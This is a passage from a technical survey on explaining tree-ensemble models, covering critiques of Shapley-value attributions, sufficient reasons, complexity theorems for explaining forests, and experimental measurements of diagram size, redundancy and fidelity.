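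The path-dependent version was meant to approximate conditional Shapley values, which average the model's output over cases that share the known values. Conditional values avoid impossible combinations of features but can give a score to a feature that the model never tests. If people with long careers tend to earn more, length of employment gets a score even in a model that tests only income. That score may be useful to someone studying applicants, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know which features the model uses.

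### Averaging over a class or a dataset

A forest has one vote share per class, and each has its own Shapley values. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) extends the underlying game from one payoff to several. Since the vote shares add up to 1, a feature's scores for the different classes add up to 0. With Ben as the baseline, Ana's income and debt each get 1/2 for "refuse", −1/2 for "approve" and 0 for "refer", yet changing either feature to Ben's value would get her a referral. Each feature scores 0 for "refer" because it adds a vote for that class if it is switched to Ana's value first and removes one if it is switched second, and the Shapley value averages the two.

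A class-level attribution is the average of a class's scores over the cases in that class. Suppose the lender refuses Ana and Eve, and Eve has an income of 40, a debt of 60 and five years of employment. Against Ben, Eve's scores for "refuse" are 1/6 for income and 1/2 for debt, so the averages for the two women are 1/3 for income and 1/2 for debt. Under the class formula, "debt is at least 40 and income is under 50", every refusal requires both conditions, but the averages make debt look more important than income.

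For a global ranking, people usually average the absolute values of the scores over all cases, because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel. If the same cases also serve as the background for interventional values, every feature's signed average is exactly 0, since swapping the explained case and the background case reverses the sign of each score. Taking absolute values prevents this but discards the direction of each effect. *φ-Table* (2025) adds that the usual ranking lacks a summary of uncertainty, fidelity and stability.

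Averages also hide who is affected. Employment changes the loan forest's decision only for applicants with a debt under 40 and an income from 30 up to 50. If few applicants are in this group, employment may rank last, although it determines the decision for everyone in it. Lundberg and colleagues keep the individual scores and display many of them together, so that such groups are visible.

A feature can score 0 even when the model uses it. Suppose two yes-or-no features always agree in the data, with "yes" and "no" equally common. A model returns 0 if both are "no", 1 if the first is "yes", and 2 if only the second is "yes". The first feature's interventional score is then 0 for every case in the data. Yet when the second feature is "yes", changing the first from "yes" to "no" raises the output from 1 to 2. This matters because scientists tend to simply aggregate local scores when they want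 a global picture, as *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) observes.

The alternative is to apply Shapley's formula to a property of the whole model. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes a measure called SAGE, here with the value function

V(S) = −E[(f(X) − v(S; X))²],

where v(S; X) is the best guess of the model's output from the features in S. With no features known, V is minus the variance of the output, and with all of them known it is 0. The importances therefore add up to the variance, and none is negative. A feature scores 0 only if knowing it never improves the guess, whatever else is known. *Regional Explanations* (2026) considers such global values easier to interpret than local ones, since one can read them as percentages of the output's variance. They still depend on how the features are correlated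 in the data, and they don't show which way a feature pushes the output.

### Can an irrelevant feature get the highest score?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that even exact Shapley values mislead people. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they show that irrelevant features can get nonzero scores and outrank relevant ones, and that relevant features can score 0.

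*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no features. It is equivalent to an alarm that sounds if its mute switch is off and exactly one of three sensors is triggered. In the case to be explained, the switch is off and no sensor is triggered, so the alarm is silent. The three sensor readings guarantee silence whatever the switch's position, and all three are needed, so the switch is irrelevant. But its Shapley value is 0.17, larger in absolute terms than the −0.12 each sensor gets.

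The score arises because the value function averages over all sixteen combinations of the features, and with the switch off the alarm sounds in three of eight combinations instead of three of sixteen. The positive sign correctly indicates that an unmuted alarm is more likely to sound. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence of the score, because in this case the switch plays no part in keeping the alarm silent or in making it sound.

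They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. This is less common per prediction, occurring for 105,184 of 1,048,544 inputs, or about one in ten. An irrelevant feature ranked first for only 1,664 inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of variables.

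Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, found the same problem in two published decision trees. It affected 19.7% of inputs to a tree that diagnoses meningitis and about 17% of inputs to one that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. In five decision diagrams built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. For the trees, they counted every combination of feature values once, however rare it might be among real patients or fruit.

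The disagreement shows in one of the meningitis cases, where the tree gives a positive diagnosis to a patient without petechiae, small spots on the skin. Other features guarantee the diagnosis, so the absence of spots is irrelevant, but it gets a score of −0.14, while two relevant features get 0.04 each. The negative score makes sense as a measure of evidence, because spots alone would have been enough for the diagnosis in other cases and this patient has none. But a doctor who read the ranking as a list of reasons for the diagnosis would start with the missing spots, even though the diagnosis would be the same with or without them.

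One of several objections Huang and Marques-Silva respond to is that Shapley values and sufficient reasons may simply measure different things. They answer that a score cannot be a reasonable measure of importance if it gives 0 to a feature that settles the prediction and the largest value to one that has no effect on it. They also quote an influential 2010 paper on Shapley values, according to which any feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. But Shapley's axiom guarantees a 0 only if the feature never changes v, whichever other features are known. The mute switch does change v, so its score doesn't violate the axiom. The paper's statement is wrong only if "no influence" is read in the everyday sense of "no influence in this case".

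Another objection is that the results depend on which version of Shapley values one uses. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that their first experiments with baselines showed even more problems. The loan forest also has a problem when Carl is the baseline for Ana and the output is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Giving Carl only Ana's debt gets him refused, and giving him only her income does not, so debt scores 1 and income scores 0. These scores correctly explain why Ana was refused and Carl was not, but she would be wrong to conclude that her income doesn't matter, because an income of 50 would get her a referral.

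The critics no longer reject Shapley values and instead propose replacing the value function, v. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem to this function rather than to Shapley's formula, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes alternatives to it. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) recommend setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

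| Output explained for Ana | Compared with | Income | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes to refuse | Ben | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Share of votes to refuse | Carl | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Share of votes to approve | Dina | −1/2 | −1/3 | 1/6 |
| Refusal, as 1 or 0 | Carl | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the known features guarantee refusal | nobody | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The corrected scores are more informative when a case has several sufficient reasons. The orchid with two reasons, "fragrant and sympodial" and "leaves, large flowers and sympodial", gets 7/12 for sympodial growth, 1/4 for fragrance, and 1/12 each for leaves and large flowers. Sympodial growth scores highest because both reasons include it. But the scores don't show which outcome a feature favours or how close the vote was. Ben's approval gets the same scores as Ana's refusal, 1/2 for income and 1/2 for debt.

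Létoffé and colleagues compared a tool for these scores, nuSHAP, with SHAP on 50 cases from each of ten tabular datasets. They measured how much the two tools' feature rankings overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gave most weight to the top few features. For boosted trees, the average overlap was between 0.05 and 0.43, depending on the dataset and on whether they ranked SHAP's scores by absolute value. They report "essentially no correlation", although the average was 0.84 for a single tree trained on the Iris data. They used SHAP's general-purpose algorithms instead of TreeSHAP, and nuSHAP checked guarantees only on a sample of inputs. The experiment shows that the two scores often disagree, but the results are a reason to prefer nuSHAP only for readers who already want scores to reflect sufficient reasons.

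SHAP's defenders appeal mainly to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence based on SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness", significant discoveries in science, engineering and business, and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. They reply that popularity does not establish rigour and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions they drew with SHAP. Marques-Silva (2026) called rigorous explainability with SHAP and two similar tools a "myth" in a July talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A record of discoveries counts in favour of using SHAP to find patterns worth testing, but it is weak evidence that a particular refusal depended on its top-ranked feature.

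Researchers outside this group have also questioned the scores. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining answers to database queries, takes up the critique and suggests other measures derived from Shapley values. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) argues that interpreting the scores as importance is ambiguous and notes that game theory offers many other ways to divide a payoff.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a set of scores reveals about the model. With d features, the scores give d equations about 2ᵈ − 1 unknown averages of the model's output. The loan forest has three equations for seven unknowns, and a model with 20 features has 20 equations for over a million. If the model could be almost any function, many very different functions fit both the data and the scores. The scores narrow down the possibilities only if the reader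 already knows that the model is of some simple kind, and the user of a large tree ensemble usually does not know this.

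## Theorems on the cost of each kind of explanation

TreeSHAP scores features quickly even for a large forest, but a sufficient reason requires a search for a counterexample, which can be very slow. Complexity theory explains this difference by classifying problems according to how fast the computing time grows with the size of the input. Here, the input is the ensemble and the case to be explained.

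In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used complexity theory to compare types of model. They call one type more interpretable than another if the same question about it falls into an easier class of problems, though they do not claim that this is the right notion of interpretability. The theorems cover the work of producing an explanation but not the work of reading it. A tree with 10,000 leaves therefore counts as easy to interpret because a program can quickly check any claim about it, although nobody could take in the whole tree.

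### Five classes of problems

- **P** contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Classifying one applicant is in P.
- **NP** contains yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does the forest refuse anyone with an income over 100?" is in NP, because one such applicant settles it.
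- **coNP** contains the problems in which every "no" has such evidence. "Does the forest refuse everyone with Ana's debt?" is in coNP, because one applicant with that debt and another outcome refutes it.
- **The second level of the polynomial hierarchy** contains problems such as "Do some k of Ana's features guarantee her refusal?" Here it is not enough for someone to name the features, because checking the guarantee is itself a coNP problem.
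- **#P** contains counting problems, such as how many possible applicants the forest refuses.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. A hard problem is complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the complete problems of the last four classes, but nobody has proved it.

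If P ≠ NP, a hardness result means that no exact algorithm is fast on every ensemble. A good solver may still handle most of the ensembles that people train. A problem in P can also be slow to solve, since the running time could grow as the tenth power of the input size. Ordyniak and colleagues, who proved many of the results below, advise caution about drawing immediate practical conclusions.

### One tree against many

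Bassan and colleagues compare a single tree with a tree ensemble on five tasks. Their proofs assume yes-or-no features and two classes, though they argue that the findings extend to numerical features and more classes. The ensembles may combine their trees' outputs by voting or by adding weighted scores.

| Task | One tree | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set of features is sufficient | P | coNP-complete |
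| Find the smallest change that alters the class | P | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | complete for the second level |
| Count the inputs that keep the class when some features are fixed | P | #P-complete |
| Compute Shapley values for the predicted class | P | #P-hard |

A single tree is easy to explain because each input reaches exactly one leaf. To find the smallest change that gives an input the other class, a program counts how many feature values would have to change to reach each leaf of that class, and takes the minimum. To count inputs, it adds up the share that each leaf covers. For example, a leaf whose path tests three of the free features covers one eighth of the inputs. In an ensemble, the program must also determine which leaves of different trees the same input can reach, and the number of combinations multiplies with every tree.

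The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even in one tree. A program can quickly check whether a given set of features is sufficient, but there may be too many sets to check.

Unless P equals NP, no method can convert every forest into one equivalent tree, and so explain it globally and exactly, in polynomial time. A program can check any sufficient reason on a single tree in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time conversion would put the coNP-complete problem in the table's first row in P. The same argument applies to decision diagrams. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that forests are just as hard to explain when all their trees test features in the same order.

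### Turning a formula into a forest

The hardness proofs translate logical formulas into forests. Take a formula made of terms joined by "or", such as

(job and guarantor) or (no job) or (no guarantor).

Deciding whether a formula of this shape is true in every case is coNP-complete, even if no term has more than three conditions. Bassan and colleagues turn such a formula into a forest with a construction adapted from Izza and Marques-Silva:

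1. For each of the n terms, build a tree that votes "yes" if the term is true and "no" otherwise.
2. Add n − 1 trees that vote "yes" for everyone.

The forest has 2n − 1 trees, so a majority takes n votes. The n − 1 constant trees all vote "yes", which leaves "yes" one vote short unless the tree for a true term adds another. The forest therefore returns "yes" exactly when the formula is true. In the example, the forest has five trees, two of which ignore the applicant, and it approves everyone because each applicant satisfies one of the three terms.

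The empty set of features is a sufficient reason for an approval exactly when the forest approves everyone, which happens only if the formula is always true. A fast way to check sufficient reasons would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in coNP.

Ordyniak and colleagues trace most of their own hardness results for ensembles to the same question, whether the model ever predicts more than one class. If it predicts only one, the empty set is a sufficient reason for every case, no contrastive explanation exists, and the empty condition guarantees that class. A method that finds minimal explanations of any of these types can therefore also determine whether the model always predicts the same class.

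The theorem implies little about ordinary forests, such as one trained on loan applications, because the constructed forest looks nothing like them. Almost half of its trees are constant, and each of the others tests for a single combination of answers.

The proof for the smallest sufficient reason is harder because the underlying formulas contain variables that must stay out of the explanation. Bassan and colleagues point out that earlier proofs, including one by Audemard and colleagues, did not keep them out. Bassan and colleagues instead eliminate these variables from the formula in polynomial time. As written, this step cannot work unless P equals NP, since it would also quickly decide whether any formula with short terms is always true. The theorem still holds, because the proof can be repaired by replacing each unwanted variable with k + 1 copies joined by "and", all true in the case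 to be explained. The formula stays small enough because its terms are short. An explanation with at most k features always leaves at least one copy of each variable free, so it gains nothing by fixing the others.

### Small trees or few trees

Keeping an ensemble's trees small does not make it easier to explain in the worst case. The trees in the construction above need only three tests each, and Ordyniak and colleagues use trees with two tests and three leaves, the size of the loan trees. They encode the problem of finding k people in a group who all know each other. For every two strangers, the forest contains many trees that vote "no" if both are selected. For every person, one tree votes "yes" if that person is selected, and constant trees set the threshold so that the forest outputs "yes" only for k people who all know each other. Finding a change to the empty selection that turns the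 forest's "no" into a "yes" therefore requires finding such a group.

Reducing the number of trees makes explanations easier to compute, because k trees with m leaves each can be joined into a single tree with at most mᵏ leaves, which is polynomial in m for a fixed k. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a tree with at most a million leaves. A hundred trees with three leaves each have the same total of 300 leaves, but the bound for them is about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. For ensembles of linear models, however, they find that two models are enough to make every task in the table hard.

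This helps little for most forests. With ten trees of 100 leaves each, the upper bound is already 10²⁰, and forests often have a hundred trees or more, though pruning can keep the actual tree far smaller. Bassan and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can remove the number of trees from the exponent unless the number of leaves per tree is limited as well. Fixing the number of trees moves the problem of finding the smallest sufficient reason from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy down to NP. The problem is still NP-hard, even for one tree, but a solver for NP problems can handle it. For a fixed number of trees, a sufficient reason from which nothing can be cut can be found in polynomial time, though a shorter one may exist.

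Limiting the length of an explanation makes contrastive explanations easier to find, but not sufficient reasons. With 57 yes-or-no features, there are 30,913 ways of changing up to three of them. A program can test each change by running the forest once on the changed input, however many trees the forest has. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that this works for any model that classifies inputs quickly. A sufficient reason is harder to check because it has to guarantee the prediction for every input that shares the listed feature values. Even checking whether the empty set is a sufficient reason, which means checking that the forest predicts the same class for every input, is coNP-complete.

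### Why TreeSHAP is fast anyway

TreeSHAP and the theorem in the last row of the table concern different outputs of the same forest, so TreeSHAP's speed does not contradict the theorem.

Let f(x) be 1 if the forest approves x and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that all combinations of n yes-or-no features are equally likely. The Shapley values for x add up to f(x) minus the average of f, and that average is the share of possible applicants whom the forest approves. Anyone who has the scores can therefore work out

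number of approved inputs = 2ⁿ · (f(x) − Σᵢ φᵢ).

If a forest encodes a formula in disjunctive normal form, the number of inputs it classifies as positive is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. Counting these assignments is #P-hard because the terms overlap, even though finding one only requires satisfying a single term. Shapley values for the winning class are therefore at least as hard to compute.

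TreeSHAP instead attributes the share of votes or, in boosted trees, the total score. Both are sums over the trees, unlike the winner of the vote, so TreeSHAP can treat each tree separately.

Two forests can have the same average share of approval votes but approve different proportions of applicants. Suppose half of all applicants have a job and, independently, half have a guarantor. Forest A consists of three identical trees that approve everyone with a job. In forest B, one tree approves everyone with a job, another everyone with a guarantor, and the third everyone with exactly one of the two. Each of the six trees approves half the applicants, so the average vote share is 1/2 in both forests. But by majority vote, forest A approves half the applicants, while forest B approves the three quarters who have a job, a guarantor, or both. A program can calculate the average vote share from each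 tree separately, but to count approvals it needs information about which trees approve the same applicants.

An applicant with both a job and a guarantor gets two of the three votes in forest B. The scores for the vote share add up to 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, and those for the decision add up to 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. TreeSHAP measures how features contribute to the votes, not to the resulting decision, so its speed is no evidence that a forest's decisions are easy to explain.

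### The features that matter anywhere

It seems natural that explaining one prediction should be easier than explaining all of them. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, found a task for which the opposite is true. They call a set S of features a global sufficient reason if its values always determine the class:

f(x) = f(z) for all inputs x and z that agree on S.

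For Tree 1 of the loan forest, S consists of income and debt. An applicant with an income of 60 has a shorter reason, income alone, but S has to work for every applicant.

For a single tree, a program can find the smallest global sufficient reason in polynomial time, but finding the smallest sufficient reason for one prediction is NP-complete. The difference arises because each classifier has only one minimal global sufficient reason, by a uniqueness theorem, while one prediction can have an enormous number of minimal reasons. For example, if a rule approves anyone who passes at least 10 of 20 tests, an applicant who passes all 20 has 184,756 minimal reasons, one for every choice of ten tests.

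To see why, take two sufficient sets and two inputs, x and z, that agree on the features the sets share. Build a third input with x's values on the first set and z's values on the second. It must have the same class as x, which it matches on the first set, and as z, which it matches on the second. So x and z have the same class, and the shared features alone are sufficient. A program can therefore delete unnecessary features in any order and always reach the same set. To check whether a set is sufficient for a tree, it verifies that the paths to every two leaves of different classes conflict on some feature in the set.

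The argument assumes that the third input can occur. If two features always agree in reality, either one alone may be enough to predict the model's output, and then there are two minimal sets.

A duality theorem connects these sets with explanations of single cases. A sufficient reason for one case shares a feature with every contrastive explanation of that case, and a global sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive explanation of every case. Similarly, a set of features whose change can alter the class of every input shares a feature with every sufficient reason of every case. The smallest global sufficient reason is the smallest set that shares a feature with all the contrastive explanations. It contains exactly the features that can each alter the class alone in at least one case, because if changing two features together alters the class, changing them one at a time must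 alter it at one of the two steps.

Such a set lists features without describing the model. For the loan forest, the set is income, debt and employment, which is everything the lender records. It includes no thresholds, and it would be the same if the forest swapped its approvals and refusals. A feature is included even if it matters for only one applicant in a million. Nobody could predict an outcome from the set, so it is not a global explanation in the strict sense.

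The uniqueness and duality theorems hold for any classifier with yes-or-no features, including a forest. Bassan, Amir and Katz prove the complexity result for single trees but not for ensembles, so it does not automatically extend to forests. They also show that the comparison is reversed for linear models, where finding the smallest reason for one prediction is in P and finding the smallest global set is coNP-complete.

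### Guarantees for one class

Ordyniak and colleagues use "global" for conditions that guarantee or rule out one class, but these are class-level explanations. For a single tree, a program can find a minimal set of conditions that guarantees a class in polynomial time. It starts with the conditions on the path to any leaf of that class and removes each one in turn if the rest still guarantee the class.

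Ordyniak and colleagues prove, however, that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the shortest guarantee unless a widely held assumption about complexity classes is false. They could not establish whether the problem is NP-hard. The smallest "global" explanation of a tree is therefore easy to find under the definition used by Bassan, Amir and Katz, but hard to find under the one used by Ordyniak and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a tree has only one minimal set of features that matter anywhere, whereas a guarantee also specifies values, and one class can have a great many minimal guarantees.

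Finding a minimal guarantee for a class is coNP-hard in a tree ensemble, and so is finding a minimal sufficient reason for one case.

Replacing the forest with rules may not make exact reasoning easier. A rule list of the form "approve if any of these terms is true, otherwise refuse" is a formula of the kind used in the hardness proofs. Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding minimal sufficient reasons for such lists is coNP-hard even if every rule has at most three conditions. A program can easily analyse a list of three rules, but a long list can be harder to analyse than a tree.

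### Accepting a high probability

An exact global set includes every feature that ever matters. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look instead for a set K of at most k features that usually determines the class. They choose K to maximise

P[f(x) = f(z)], with x drawn from D and z drawn from D given z_K = x_K.

The formula measures how often the model gives the same class to a random applicant x and a second random applicant z who has the same values as x for the features in K. D is a probability distribution in which the features are independent and every value can occur. If x is a particular applicant, the formula measures how well K explains the model's prediction for that applicant.

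Suppose the loan forest only distinguishes "approved" from "not approved", and each income band, debt range and employment range is equally likely.

| Features the two applicants share | Chance of the same class |
|---|---|
| none | 62.5% |
| employment | 63.9% |
| income | 70.8% |
| debt | 75.0% |
| income and employment | 75.0% |
| debt and employment | 77.8% |
| income and debt | 91.7% |
| all three | 100% |

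The best single feature is debt, and the best pair is income and debt. The exact set would also need employment. The first row shows that these percentages do not start from zero, because most applicants are not approved and two applicants picked at random often get the same result.

Koriche and Bounia's algorithm only needs to query the classifier, so it works on forests and other models with two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a set whose chance of disagreement is within ε of the best possible for k features. Its running time is polynomial in the number of features, (ck/ε)ᵏ and ln(1/δ), where c is the largest number of values any feature can take. This makes it practical only for short explanations. For a single prediction, the corresponding problem is NP-hard even if the model is one decision tree.

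The algorithm treats the classifier as a weighted sum of simple functions, each depending on certain features. The chance of agreement for K is (1 + W)/2, where W is the sum of the squared weights of the functions that depend only on features in K. The algorithm estimates the large weights from queries, discards features that contribute little, and tries every set of up to k of the remaining features.

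This lets the new algorithm detect features that matter only in combination. In one artificial test, a greedy method, which adds the most helpful feature at each step, picked a decoy and stopped because none of the important features helped by itself. The new algorithm found the right set in all 40 runs. On nine real classification tasks with neural networks, it found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, against 211 for the greedy method. The practical gain was small, however. The largest shortfall Koriche and Bounia report for the greedy method is 1.8 percentage points, and that method took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took up to 41 minutes.

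The formal guarantee was also weak in these experiments. The experiments used ε = 0.35, which allows a disagreement rate 35 percentage points above the best possible, although the rate cannot exceed 50% even if K is empty. The results were much better than the guarantee required, so they are stronger evidence for the method than the theorem is.

For a network trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending, the best three tests were whether a person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are under 25. Two people with the same results on all three tests get the same prediction about 86% of the time, but the set does not show which prediction they get. Because D treats the tests as independent, the calculation also includes people who are both over 31 and under 25.

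## Measurements on trained forests: size, time, redundancy and fidelity

The complexity proofs use forests constructed to be difficult. On forests trained on ordinary data, exact methods sometimes finish in a fraction of a second and sometimes produce a diagram with millions of nodes.

### Circuits against diagrams

Ji and Darwiche built class circuits for forests on 19 public datasets, with 15 to 100 trees per forest and at most four tests on any path. They also list figures, taken from the 2025 paper by Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen, for whole-model diagrams made with Gossen and Steffen's method. Six of the datasets show the range. Ecoli is about where proteins are located in a bacterium, banknote is about forgeries, and xd6, twonorm and waveform-21 are artificial.

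| Dataset | Features | Trees | Nodes in forest | All class circuits: nodes (seconds) | Diagram: nodes (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xd6 | 9 | 100 | 2,858 | 4,610 (0.2) | 46 (0.2) |
| Iris | 4 | 100 | 1,084 | 25,125 (2.1) | 1,802 (2.6) |
| banknote | 4 | 100 | 1,996 | 5,887 (0.2) | 57,066 (64) |
| ecoli | 7 | 100 | 1,117 | 83,106 (7.1) | 1,109,022 (3,297) |
| twonorm | 20 | 15 | 465 | 835 (0.01) | 9,286,188 (2,246) |
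| waveform-21 | 21 | 15 | 465 | 2,202 (0.1) | 33,892,041 (593) |

The circuits had fewer nodes on 15 of the 19 datasets, usually by a factor of more than 200. Even with 1,000 trees per forest, the slowest case took 324 seconds and produced 3.8 million nodes.

The comparison is rough because Ji and Darwiche trained their own forests, matching only the number of trees and the depth, and the diagram times come from someone else's experiment. On the threeOf9 dataset, the published diagram has three nodes and makes a single test, while Ji and Darwiche's decision graphs average 39 nodes per class, so the two forests probably compute different functions. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the gap of nearly an hour on ecoli is hard to attribute to different computers or random seeds.

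A circuit can be small and still be hard to read. In all 19 cases the circuits have more nodes than the forest they describe. They stay fairly small because building them skips the hard step of working out which feature values lead to each outcome of the vote. The circuit for refusals in the loan forest was "(a or b) and ((a and b) or c)", where each letter stands for one tree's condition for refusing. That formula only restates the three trees and the voting rule. It still has to be simplified to get "debt is at least 40 and income is under 50", and nobody can do that by hand for a hundred trees.

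Looking up a single case is also harder in a circuit than in a diagram, where the reader only has to follow one path. In a circuit, the reader has to start from the statements about single features and work upwards through the "and"s and "or"s, many of which combine the results of dozens of trees. The twonorm diagram has nine million nodes, so it is useless as an overview, but each case still follows a single path through it.

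Ji and Darwiche's slower version, which produces decision graphs, loses much of the saving in size and time. For 25 trees trained on wine data with 13 features, the circuit for one class has about 1,600 nodes on average, while the decision graph has 2.6 million and took 53 minutes per class to build. They used fewer than 50 trees for this step on seven of the 19 datasets, and only nine on waveform-21.

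### How 10,000 trees can fit in a small diagram

These results seem to conflict with *Large Random Forests*, which reports diagrams for forests of 10,000 trees on six datasets. With infeasible paths removed, the sizes were:

- lenses: 11 nodes
- balance scale: 144
- vote: 1,148
- Iris: 1,267
- tic-tac-toe: 1,529
- breast cancer: 3,760

The breast cancer forest had about 5.5 million nodes. Classifying one case from the vote data took 69,217 steps on average in the forest and 8.3 in the diagram. The paper doesn't report how long the diagrams took to construct.

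A diagram's size seems to depend more on how many different tests the trees can contain than on the number of trees. The Iris diagram for 10,000 trees is smaller than the one in the table for 100, although the two forests had different settings. The lenses data describe patients by four features with two or three possible values each, which allows only 24 different patients. The balance scale data allow 625 inputs. On data like these, the trees soon run out of new tests, and each further tree only adds votes to regions that already exist. The forest's majority decisions also stabilize as it grows, so an extra tree rarely changes the final function.

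Waveform-21 is at the other extreme. Its 15 full trees contain 225 tests on 21 numerical features, and almost every test can have its own threshold. A diagram has to represent how all these tests interact.

A forest with few features can also produce a large diagram. The Iris and banknote datasets both have four features, and both forests had 100 trees, but the banknote diagram is about 30 times larger. A plausible explanation is that the banknote data allow more thresholds. They contain 1,372 notes with much finer measurements, while the Iris data contain 150 flowers measured to the nearest millimetre. None of these studies tested this explanation by varying the number of distinct values while holding everything else fixed.

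The method's ability to handle 10,000 trees is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work on a new dataset. A lender whose forms offer a few income bands is more likely to get a small diagram than one that records income to the cent.

### An exact explanation of a poor model

The same data can also give diagrams of very different sizes. In the seed experiment by Murtovi and colleagues, whole-model diagrams ranged from 138 to 519 nodes. For one species, a class diagram of 3 nodes scored 100% on prediction and one of 40 nodes scored 33%.

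The paper mentions this as an observation in its conclusion, without giving the number of seeds or defining the score. The definition matters because if the score is the share of flowers for which the diagram correctly answers "is it this species?", then 33% is worse than always answering "no", which is right for two thirds of the Iris flowers. The experiment is worth repeating with many seeds and a proper test set.

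Both class diagrams in the example described exactly which flowers their forests assigned to the species, but one of the forests was wrong about most of those flowers. The diagrams don't mark the branches where a forest is mistaken. To find those branches, someone has to compare the forest's predictions with flowers whose species is known.

Ji and Darwiche's forests show a similar spread in accuracy. The wine forest classified all 27 test samples correctly, and the appendicitis forest classified 11 of 16 patients correctly. The formulas describe both forests equally well, so a doctor who read the appendicitis formulas as medical knowledge would also learn the forest's errors.

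The seed result also matters to anyone who retrains a model regularly. If the forest changes by chance, its exact explanation changes too, and a customer may get a different reason next month even though neither the data nor the lender's intentions have changed.

### Unnecessary tests in published and learned trees

Some of a tree's tests are unnecessary for a given prediction, and the earlier theorem showed that every tree representing certain rules has such tests. Izza and colleagues measured how common they are in practice. They trained single trees on 67 public datasets with Interpretable AI, which is meant to produce readable trees, and with an older program called ITI. They limited the Interpretable AI trees to six tests per path.

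On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one feature that could be removed without weakening the guarantee. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible inputs.

Redundancy varied widely around these averages. In the Interpretable AI tree for a dataset about cars, 86% of the paths had unnecessary features, which made up an average of 45% of the features on those paths. In the trees for recognising letters and handwritten digits, almost no path had any.

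The number of classes may explain part of this. In a two-class tree with two tests on different features, one of the two lower leaves must have the same class as the upper leaf. The path to that lower leaf then includes a first test it does not need, as with the lender's warning signs. With more classes, the leaves can all differ, as in Tree 1 of the loan forest, which has two tests and three different outcomes, and whose paths are all minimal. The letter data has 26 classes, so two branches less often lead to the same one. The number of classes can't be the full explanation, though, since a two-class tree for bank marketing had redundancy on only 5% of its paths.

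Izza and colleagues also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and papers. Every tree had at least one path with an unnecessary feature, and the share of such paths ranged from 11% to 80%. Eight of the trees have three leaves, and each of these has exactly one redundant path, as expected from the argument above. A larger tree from a medical paper has 20 paths, 65% of them redundant. Redundancy was no lower in the published examples from two programs that search for the smallest or sparsest tree, where between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant.

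Izza and colleagues' most striking figures come from very deep trees. One path in a tree for thyroid disease has 40 tests, while its minimal reasons have five or six features. The thyroid data have only 21 features, so the path must test some of them repeatedly, and at most 16 can be redundant, about three for every necessary one. They overstate this ratio when they conclude that such cases have over seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones.

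Removing the excess takes little time. It took an average of 0.06 seconds per Interpretable AI tree, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree, and an average of 0.29 seconds per ITI tree. These times are for single trees, so they apply to a forest only once someone has converted it into a single tree of manageable size.

### Reasons for single predictions in forests

Finding a sufficient reason in a forest without a conversion requires a solver. In 2021, Yacine Izza and Joao Marques-Silva published a method for random forests that uses a SAT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true. Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that solver-based methods can still handle the most trees, but object that these methods normally compute one explanation at a time.

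Their own decision graphs take a long time to build but then give every sufficient reason for a case. In tests on up to 100 cases per dataset, listing all the reasons for a case took less than a second on average for 15 of the 19 datasets. For ecoli with 50 trees, building the graphs took about 192 seconds for each of the five classes, and listing a case's reasons then took around a ten-thousandth of a second. This suits a lender that has to explain thousands of decisions by the same forest, though a solver is probably better for explaining a single refusal.

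The number of reasons varied enormously:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Sufficient reasons per case | Seconds to list them | Features to change to alter the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 100 | 1.0 | under 0.001 | 1.0 |
| ecoli | 7 | 50 | 2.1 | under 0.001 | 1.0 |
| wine | 13 | 25 | 40 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| ring | 20 | 25 | 132 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 761 | 77 | 1.7 |

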